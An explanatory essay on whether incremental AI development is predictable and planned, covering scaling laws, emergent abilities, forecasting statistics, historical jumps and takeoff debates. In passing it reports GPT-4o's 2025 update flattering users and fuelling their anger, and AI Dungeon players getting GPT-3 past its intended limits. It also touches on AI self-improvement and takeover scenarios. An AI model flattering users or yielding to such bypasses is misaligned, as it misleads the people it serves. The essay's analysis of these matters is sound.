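# Is step-by-step AI development predictable and planned?

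## What is step-by-step AI development, and what about it could be predicted?

Step-by-step, or incremental, AI development means building each system as a limited change to the one before it. The developer adds computing power or data, revises the training method, or trains an existing model a little further, then releases the result as a new version. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have mostly been developed this way. People often call this process predictable and planned, in contrast to sudden, unexpected breakthroughs. Whether that description fits depends on what one is trying to predict, and to judge that, one needs to know roughly how a model is made.

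### How a language model comes into being

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. The function contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which start out random. An explainer on language models from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that programmers write the procedure by which the network learns, rather than setting the parameters by hand, and find out what it has learned only when they test it afterwards.

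To train the network, a program feeds it a stretch of text from the *training data*, compares its probabilities for the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that word more likely. The *loss* measures the model's error. For a single word, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives a loss of 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text, and lower is better. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

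*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after a summit in 2023, divides AI development into stages and estimates that the largest training runs probably use more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers first collect and clean the data. *Pretraining* then takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. *Post-training* prepares the base model for use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule rates them, and further training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. They alternate this training with tests on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. They also build software around the model, often called a *harness*, that gives it tools, memory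 and repeated attempts. After release, they monitor the model and continue to update it.

### What one step consists of

Companies disclose little about how they build their most advanced models, but they have documented some steps in detail. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one such step, a new family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The new models keep the Transformer, the network design that most current language models use. Like their predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, they divide the network into many "experts", so the larger model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one word. They also reuse, unchanged, a technique for predicting several words at once. Where the report gives no new setting, the models use the one from DeepSeek-V3.

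Three large parts of the design are new: the attention mechanism, which relates each word to the words before it; the connections that carry signals from layer to layer; and the optimiser, which turns errors into changes of the parameters. DeepSeek pretrained the larger model on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In post-training, it made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Much of the redesign was meant to reduce the computation needed for long texts. DeepSeek estimates that, at a length of a million tokens, the new model needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed. So a single step can combine an increase in scale with several changes of method, and it would be hard to tell from outside what effect each one had.

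Other steps are much smaller. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year, each involving new post-training. Its engineers often tested many minor adjustments separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it before launch.

### Four things one might want to predict

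Before a developer takes the next step, someone might want to predict what will go into that step, how low the loss will be, how the model will score on a particular task, or what people will find the model can do once they have it.

The *inputs* to a training run are its chips, data, cost and date. For the next run, these are mostly the developer's own decisions, so an insider can find them in a budget. Inputs to later runs have to be forecast, though forecasters can draw on years of steady growth. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. They put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. That wide range suggests that even inputs are hard to predict, because investors may lose patience, or electricity and good data may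 run short.

Developers can't set the *loss* directly, because it is a property of the trained model. But it falls along a smooth curve when model size, data and training compute grow together, and a *scaling law* is a formula that researchers fit to that curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes the deviations from the fit as tiny over several orders of magnitude. A forecast from a scaling law is usually good if the inputs are known and the training method keeps working as it did for the smaller models.

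People mostly want to know whether a model can add, write a working program or pass an exam, and the score on such a *downstream task* is harder to forecast than the loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text. Sums make up a tiny part of that text, so performance on them can change quickly while the average changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. One of their examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%.

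Researchers call such abilities *emergent*. Jason Wei and Rishi Bommasani define them in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) as abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Researchers disagree about whether the suddenness comes from the models or from how they are scored. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Forecasts of pretraining loss account for neither, which has made prediction harder still.

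The hardest thing to predict is what people will find the model can do once they use it. Nobody can forecast a score on a test that no one has thought to write. The makers of AI Dungeon, a computer game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, according to Ganguli and colleagues. Users also discover better ways of asking. CSET gives the example of telling a model to think step by step, which can make it much better at mathematical problems with no further training. Tests run before that discovery therefore understate what the model can do. More generally, tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

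AI systems can also be less useful than expected. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, though the programmers believed the tools were speeding them up. They use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how well a system performs in tests and how useful it is in practice.

Difficulty rises from inputs to loss to score to use because each forecast needs the one before it and something more. Predicting a score from the loss requires knowing how the task depends on general skill at predicting text. Predicting use from scores requires guessing what a very large number of strangers will try. The order is only a rule of thumb, since a score on a test where models already get nearly perfect scores is surely easier to predict than a company's budget five years from now. But it seems about right for a given developer's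 next step.

### Continuous, predictable, planned

People also tend to confuse "predictable" with "safe" and "easy to react to", though progress can have some of these properties without the others. The essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name*, which is about the debate over "takeoff" (the passage from today's AI to far more powerful systems), mentions in passing that people describe continuous progress as safer, more predictable and easier to react to.

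Progress is *continuous* if it makes no large jumps relative to the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Progress is *predictable* if somebody can forecast a named quantity accurately enough to act on the forecast. It is *planned* if the developer chose it in advance.

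A trend can be smooth without anybody having forecast it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of software tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success, measured by how long the tasks take a human professional, doubled roughly every seven months over six years. But the study they cite for this appeared in 2025 and fitted the trend to models that already existed, and nobody in 2019 was forecasting it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that progress may look gradual in retrospect, when one knows which metric to graph, but may not have looked gradual at the time.

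*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous path as one roughly in line with an extrapolation of past progress. Continuity in this sense does not guarantee successful forecasts, because it helps only forecasters who picked the right quantity beforehand, and even then the pace may change. A contributor to the online discussion *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* lists smoothness and predictability as separate questions because smooth progress may not follow a very predictable trend if the rate of innovation or scaling varies a lot.

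A jump can be forecast. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by passenger liner, and liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. Then Alcock and Brown flew across nonstop in around 16 hours, at about four times the liners' record speed, a gain equal to more than a century of progress at the old rate. Anybody who followed aviation could have predicted this. Aeroplanes were already much faster than ships and lacked only the range, a newspaper had offered a large prize for the crossing, and several crews were preparing to try. The crews had to estimate their flying time beforehand to know how much fuel to load.

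One GPT-4o update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, was a planned step with an unplanned result. OpenAI had chosen the changes, which included better use of user feedback and of the model's memory of past conversations, and each had looked beneficial on its own. The tests before launch generally looked good, though none measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. The updated model flattered its users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The company's early assessment was that the changes, which included a new reward for thumbs-up ratings, had together weakened the signal that was holding the flattery in check.

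OpenAI admitted that it had not wanted this, but in other cases it is unclear what the developer planned. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Writing for the company in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the company's previous model had a success rate near 0% at developing such attacks by itself. The essay *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) is sceptical and suspects that the improvement came from targeted reinforcement learning. If so, the ability was an aim of the training. Outsiders have little evidence for deciding between the two accounts.

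AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and found a step up over earlier models, in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The size of that jump is evidence about whether progress was continuous, but not about whether anyone had forecast the result or whether Anthropic had intended it.

Anyone who calls step-by-step development predictable and planned should therefore say whether they mean the inputs to the next model, its loss, its score on a named task, or what people will find it can do.

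## Why are small steps thought to be predictable and open to planning?

Most people who call small steps predictable reason that the next model will be much like the current one, so anyone who knows the current one can make a good guess about the next. Statistics, economics and the history of technology give this view some support, though less than one might expect. But an older argument for small steps, from political science and engineering, holds that people should take them because they can't predict what will happen.

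### A short forecast misses by less

Errors build up over time, so a forecast for next year should miss by less than one for ten years from now. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how quickly the errors grow and checked this against cost records for real technologies.

They start from the fact that the cost of many technologies falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. On top of this steady fall, the *drift*, each year brings a random shock that makes the technology somewhat cheaper or dearer than the drift alone would. The shocks don't fade, so next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, then

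*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

where μ is the drift and *n*(*t*) is the shock in year *t*, with a standard deviation of *K*.

A forecaster who has seen the last *m* yearly changes can take their average as an estimate of the drift and extend it τ years ahead. The forecast will go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive every year and add up, which contributes *K*²τ to the variance of the error. The estimate of the drift is also slightly off, since it rests on only *m* changes, and the effect of that mistake grows with every year of extrapolation, which contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. Together they give

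variance of the error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

With five past changes, the variance is 1.2*K*² one year ahead and 30*K*² ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond collected records for 66 technologies, from transistors to milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in a record, they forecast later costs using only the previous five changes, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were larger than the simple model implies, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. A version of the model that includes this correlation fitted the errors well, and in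 it the ten-year error is about 6.6 times the one-year error.

So short forecasts do miss by less, but a ten-year forecast covers ten times as much expected progress as a one-year forecast. Relative to the expected improvement, the ten-year error is smaller than the one-year error, by about half in the simple model and about a third in the version with correlation. For solar panels, even the direction of the price was harder to predict over one year than over seventeen. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with yearly shocks of around 15%. Farmer and Lafond estimated a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They give no one-year figure, but their formula implies a roughly one in four chance of a price rise between 2013 and 2014.

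Which of these errors matters depends on the decision. A safety team that wants to know whether the next model could exceed some dangerous level cares about the absolute error, so a short step is easier to forecast. An investor who wants to know whether the next model will be noticeably better than the last cares about the relative error and may find a short step harder. Dividing a long course of development into small steps does not make the final outcome any clearer at the start, but it lets a developer forecast again after each step, with the latest shock already in the data.

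There are several reasons to be careful about applying this to AI. The study covers unit costs, and a model's ability to write programs is a different kind of quantity. It also covers only 53 technologies that got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. And the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks. The cost of milk drifted by about 2% a year, with shocks of the same size, while the logarithm of the cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 0.84 a year, with shocks almost as large. If AI is like the other fast-moving technologies, we should expect large deviations from its trend.

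Forecasts are more accurate when they draw on more history. Farmer and Lafond used at most sixteen past changes in their main comparison. According to the simple formula, using sixteen instead of five reduces the ten-year error by about a quarter, and the actual errors also shrank. But many AI benchmarks are only a year or two old when people start extrapolating from them.

Forecasters can track effort instead of time by using an *experience curve*, also called Wright's law, which relates a technology's cost to the total quantity produced so far. Scaling laws for AI are similar, since they relate a model's loss to its inputs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, compared forecasts from experience curves with forecasts from time trends and found that they mostly miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is probably because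 production itself tends to grow at a steady rate, so both methods extend nearly the same line.

### A slightly worse version usually comes first

The best-known explanation for why AI progress should come in small steps is from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that building a slightly worse version of something is easier than building the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the slightly worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the world. He therefore expects large economic effects before the most powerful systems appear. His testable version of this claim is that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

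*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that nearly every technology combines many smaller inventions and usually works to some extent without a few of them. So although each invention may go quickly from useless to useful, the whole improves gradually. If people can do something well in a year, they can usually do it a little less well in 0.9 years. The essay gives the example of firearms, which were at first worse than crossbows. The arquebus of the fifteenth century was more damaging and easier to use, though slower and much less accurate, and muskets and rifles came later.

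The same essay gives two kinds of exception. Sometimes so few people are working on a problem that a small group can make several breakthroughs in quick succession, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight. In other cases, there is no useful intermediate stage, as with a fission bomb, which doesn't work if one essential part is missing. Companies spend so much money on AI that the first exception hardly applies, so anyone who expects a jump in AI has to argue that it fits the second.

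Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI improving its own design is unlikely to progress steadily. Astral Codex Ten traces the dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson defended the gradual view that Christiano later took up. Yudkowsky's argument at the time, which *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes at length, was about feedback. Human brains do research on computers, but the research doesn't change the brains. An AI that improves its own design would be changing the thing that does the research. Yudkowsky thought this process would either fizzle out, because each improvement made too little difference to the next, or explode. Steady growth would require the returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

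The essay replies that self-improvement, like most abilities, comes in degrees. Before there is an AI that speeds up AI research enormously, there will be one that speeds it up a little. Growth would then accelerate over a period, and powerful AI might even arrive sooner than in Yudkowsky's scenario, because the acceleration would start earlier. Anyone predicting a sudden jump has to show that AI systems slightly below some level can't sustain the process while systems slightly above it can. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds that positive feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough or far enough to dominate everything else.

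This seems right, but it only addresses continuity. Christiano also expects growth to become extremely fast eventually. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about how much the world will change before then, and neither claims that anyone could predict the date. When the two debated in 2021, Yudkowsky complained that forecasts such as Christiano's often come true in ways their makers hadn't imagined.

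Yudkowsky expects progress up to that point to be uneven as well. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, warns that progress is likely to be choppy and hard to predict. One of its examples is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The victory shocked many people, although researchers could afterwards draw a graph showing that Go programs had been improving all along.

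Christiano's principle also leaves open how long the slightly worse version will be around. He guesses that years will pass between AI that makes the economy grow by half in a year and AI that doubles it in a year. But *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* would still call the path continuous if the gap were much shorter, and a predecessor that appears two months ahead gives little warning. The principle doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see the predecessor, either. If there was a version halfway between Claude Mythos Preview and the model before it, which was much worse at hacking, it existed only inside Anthropic.

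### How often technology jumps

If most technologies improve without large jumps, that is some reason to expect the same of AI, whatever the mechanism. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough attempt to check. The researchers looked for events that people might consider sudden leaps, such as the invention of the cotton gin, and found historical data on a relevant measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They then extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early the new result had arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units, had been rising by two units a year, and reached 800 five years later, it would have made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, which the researchers would record as a discontinuity of 95 years.

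The researchers examined 38 trends this way. They also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend, because some trends were so noisy or had so few data points that even a large deviation wasn't surprising.

| Size of jump, in years of earlier progress | Jumps found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
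| More than 10 years, and clear | 20 | 16 |
| More than 100 years, and clear | 14 | 12 |

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the bottom row, because one event can appear in several trends. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the nuclear bomb and the Pyramid of Djoser. Clear jumps of more than a century occurred about once every thousand years in each trend, but they made up an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

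Whether that makes jumps rare is partly subjective. AI Impacts had earlier called them extremely rare, when it had verified only about five cases of more than ten years. Commenting on the finished investigation in *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) says jumps turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The figures are likely too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends in which they suspected a jump. AI Impacts treats the figures as a loose upper bound.

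The size of a jump also depends on which curve one chooses to extend. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Against an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, it was about 400 years early. But the navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially. Against a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Somebody forecasting ship sizes at the time would have had to choose between these curves without knowing how things would turn out. (The faster curve would have served them badly before long, since it was heading for ships of infinite size in the late 1860s.)

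There is little evidence on AI itself. The investigation includes two AI trends, and neither contains a jump of more than ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. The other trend, in image recognition accuracy, has only two years of competition results before AlexNet, a neural network that won in 2012 and did much to start the current wave of AI.

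Grace also found that features of a product, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. She suggests, as a question for further work, that people may care less about the measures that jump, so nobody has worked steadily to improve them. If so, scores on a benchmark that every AI company is trying to top should rise fairly smoothly, while an ability that nobody was aiming for could appear abruptly.

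There is a further problem with carrying these results over to AI, and it seems to me the most serious one.

The AI Impacts investigation measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so when a technology improves very fast, even a one-year jump is large. If the length of software tasks a model can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of roughly 145,000 in ten years, the threshold for a moderate discontinuity. To reach that threshold, a model would have to jump from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. An overnight jump from an hour to a month would be very surprising, but it would be too small to appear in the investigation's table.

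People could have foreseen the jump in speed that came with ballistic missiles, as well as the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must start out very fast, at around 7,000 knots. Rockets in the 1950s were improving faster than aeroplanes. Grace points out that anyone following both trends could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump as soon as rockets had the range.

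### When the forecast is also the plan

Moore's law is the usual example of a technological trend that people could rely on. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. The industry kept roughly to that pace for decades, perhaps partly because it had made that pace a goal.

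To make smaller transistors, a chipmaker needs new machines, materials and design software, mostly from other companies. These suppliers have to coordinate their timing, because a supplier has no buyers if it is ready three years early and delays everyone if it is three years late. In the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry began to publish a shared roadmap, which became international later in the decade and ran until 2016. It listed how small the parts of a chip should be in each coming year and what the equipment would have to achieve by then. It used red to mark problems that nobody knew how to solve, so companies and universities could see where to direct their research. Each company worked to the schedule because it expected the others to do so, which helped make the schedule come true.

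The roadmap can't be the whole explanation, since Moore's law had already held for more than twenty years when the industry drew up the roadmap. Many of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data also improved at a fairly steady rate, and it seems unlikely that the makers of acrylic fibre or beer had a comparable roadmap. A shared plan probably helps to keep an existing trend going, but it can't remove every physical limit. Processor clock speeds had risen along with the number of transistors, but they stalled in the mid-2000s because the chips were getting too hot.

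AI companies compete and publish no joint roadmap, but shared expectations may similarly affect the supply of their inputs. If chipmakers, electricity suppliers and investors all believe that training compute will keep growing about fivefold a year, they will build enough factories, power stations and data centres to support that growth. Scaling laws encourage this belief by giving companies a reason to expect better models if they spend more on compute. If investors lost confidence, the same mechanism could slow the growth of compute.

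The analogy with the chip industry is weaker for what AI models can do. Chip companies could schedule a halving of width by a given date because engineers knew how to specify and measure width. An AI company can set a target score on a benchmark, and may well reach it, but it can't schedule an ability that nobody has thought of. Planning makes the inputs more predictable, and perhaps the scores a company aims for.

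### Small steps for people who cannot predict

The political scientist Charles Lindblom recommended small steps for nearly the opposite reason in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, his 1959 article on how officials make policy. The textbook method was to list one's goals, survey all the ways of reaching them, predict the consequences of each and choose the best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem, because people disagree about the goals and don't know enough to predict the consequences. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from the existing policy. They have experience of similar policies, so they need to predict only the effect of the difference. If they are wrong, they can usually correct the mistake with the next small change.

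David Collingridge applied similar reasoning to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which describes a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to choose technologies in which mistakes could be found quickly and corrected at little cost.

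Software developers had the same argument. In a plan-first project, the team writes down everything the program must do, then designs it, builds it and tests it at the end. In an incremental project, the team builds a small working program early, shows it to users and revises it. Advocates of the incremental method say that users often don't know what they want until they have something to try. In the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (2001), a group of these advocates wrote that they valued "responding to change" over "following a plan".

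These reasons for taking small steps hold even if the next step is unpredictable, as long as mistakes are noticed soon, do limited damage before then, and can be reversed. The OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much met these conditions reasonably well, because users noticed within days and the company could put the old model back. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download can't withdraw the model, because it doesn't control the copies. Some mistakes also stay hidden for a long time. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice, or helps a few people commit fraud, it may take months for anyone to connect the cases.

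A small change to the model doesn't ensure a small mistake either. The officials Lindblom described could expect a slightly different policy to have slightly different effects. Whether AI developers can expect the same is disputed, so the case for correction still depends on some predictability, at least about how bad the next surprise could be.

### OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI used both lines of reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*, an early 2025 statement about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. The company says it used to imagine AGI as a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

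OpenAI bases its safety policy on the idea that AI advances in small steps. In what it calls the continuous world, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI therefore thinks releasing models helps safety, and it favours *iterative deployment*, in which it releases each model to the public, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next. If AGI came as a sudden leap, developers would learn little from earlier systems, and could only practise by treating today's models with more caution than those models need.

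Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI sounds more like Lindblom. It prefers to take incremental steps and keep measuring rather than work backwards from an imagined end state. It does not assume that theory can predict every future problem in making AI do what people intend. It also concedes that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

The two reasons are compatible as long as the surprises are small, because OpenAI can then be wrong about the details of the next model and still be right that the current one is a good guide to it. They conflict if a step is large, because the lessons from the previous model are then least reliable just when the developer needs them most. A large step was a realistic possibility, since OpenAI wrote that it was already dealing with a "new paradigm", models that reason at length before they answer.

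In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He added that some of OpenAI's systems might differ a great deal from its earlier releases. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, objected that gradual releases may expose the public to harmful abilities before the developer has dealt with them.

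Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed the statement's account of GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version because it was worried about misuse. The statement presents this as an example of caution from the days when OpenAI believed AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about the release, said OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He said none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap.

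Brundage was more worried about what the new version of the story implied for the future. He feared that if OpenAI attributes its past caution to a mistaken theory, people who urge caution will have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, or the company will keep releasing models. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

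OpenAI's release of GPT-2 fits Brundage's account, since a partial version came out first and the full model followed months later. It is harder to establish from outside what OpenAI's staff believed about AGI at the time, but Brundage's argument doesn't depend on the history. A developer can expect smooth progress and still hold a model back, release it to a few people first, or wait for more tests. If progress is continuous, developers have reason to think they can learn from the current model, but that doesn't settle how much they should learn before releasing it.

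### Smooth growth and sharp thresholds

Yudkowsky and Soares think smoothness is less reassuring than is assumed in this discussion. A quantity can rise gradually and still have drastic effects once it passes a threshold. Their main example is a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Adding uranium raises the factor smoothly, and nothing special happens to any single atom when the factor reaches one.

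The outcome changes completely, though. If a reaction begins with a million neutrons, a multiplication factor of 0.99 leaves about 43 after a thousand generations, while a factor of 1.01 produces about 21 billion. Someone who had watched the factor rise slowly from 0.95 to 0.99 would have seen a smooth trend and a reaction that died out every time.

If Anyone Builds It argues that intelligence may have thresholds where gradual growth leads to a large jump in ability. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans went to the moon and chimpanzees did not come close. Nobody knows which change made the difference, so nobody can say how far today's AI is from a similar point. Reaching it might take a model a few times larger, or an entirely new design and a decade of research.

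AI Impacts doubts that the comparison with chimpanzees applies to AI. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for ability in science or engineering. A developer who aims at those abilities from the start might well find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and to sharing inventions, more than to individual intelligence, and language models learn from the results of that sharing from the beginning.

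AI Impacts also gives an economic reply. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so its value for money wouldn't jump. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern to some extent. Grace notes that explosives had improved about fourfold per unit of weight over a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were then around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. It is much less clear that they were a cheaper way to cause an explosion.

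This works only if people know in advance where the threshold is. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach 500 metres per second because they knew what would happen at that speed, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about a threshold that nobody has located. An AI company could cross such a threshold during an ordinary upgrade that cost no more than usual.

People also disagree about how sudden the bomb was. In the online discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that the suddenness wasn't entirely due to the physics of the chain reaction, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was a large part of the work. Another replies that choosing the right measure and period can make any historical jump look gradual. Both have a point. The factories took years to build, so people inside the project had plenty of warning, while almost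 everybody else learned of the bomb when it went off.

Yudkowsky and Soares use thresholds to argue that people should act early. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on thresholds, because they believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly. But the chain reaction is a weaker example of unpredictability than they suggest, because physicists predicted it. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor out of graphite and uranium, one layer at a time. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and used the readings to predict at about which layer the reaction would sustain itself. It did so very close to where they expected.

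Small steps made that possible only because the team knew from theory what to measure and what its value would be at the threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that AI has no such theory, and they are right that nobody knows of a measure of intelligence with a known value above which AI becomes dangerous. The closest thing AI developers have is the scaling law, which predicts only a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error.

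## How do scaling laws let a developer plan a training run?

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the number of parameters and the amount of training text without comparing the options at full size. It trains many small models, fits a scaling law to their losses, and uses the fitted curve to choose the large model's size and forecast its loss. If the forecast seems to justify the cost, the developer trains the model and checks the result against the curve.

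### The formula

The most popular scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They described the final loss as

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

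where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

*E* is the loss that a perfect model trained on unlimited text would still have. Nobody could know whether "She ordered a cup of" will continue with tea or coffee, so some error is unavoidable. The size term, *A*/*N*^α, is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and the data term, *B*/*D*^β, is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. The exponents determine how quickly these terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the size term. The next doubling removes about a fifth of what is left, so it helps less.

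A program finds the constants by searching for the values that bring the formula closest to the observed losses. Hoffmann's team gave large errors less weight than squaring them would, so that a few unusual runs wouldn't distort the fit. Such a search can also stop at a mediocre fit, so they repeated it from 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations. For each token, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and calculating the corrections takes about four more operations per parameter. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can therefore double the size of the model only by halving the amount of text.

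At the best split, a small shift in either direction makes no difference. If the developer makes the model 1% larger and trains it on 1% less text, the size term shrinks by about α% and the data term grows by about β%. These changes cancel when

α*A*/*N*^α = β*B*/*D*^β.

Together with the budget rule, this implies that the best model size grows in proportion to *C*^*a*, where *C* is the training compute and *a* = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, *a* is one half, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

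Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated *a* without the formula. In one method, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Models that were too small or too large for a budget ended with a higher loss than those in between, so the lowest point on each budget's curve of loss against model size gave the best size. Their three methods gave values of *a* between 0.46 and 0.50.

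### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla's size term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.083, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.163. The forecast loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

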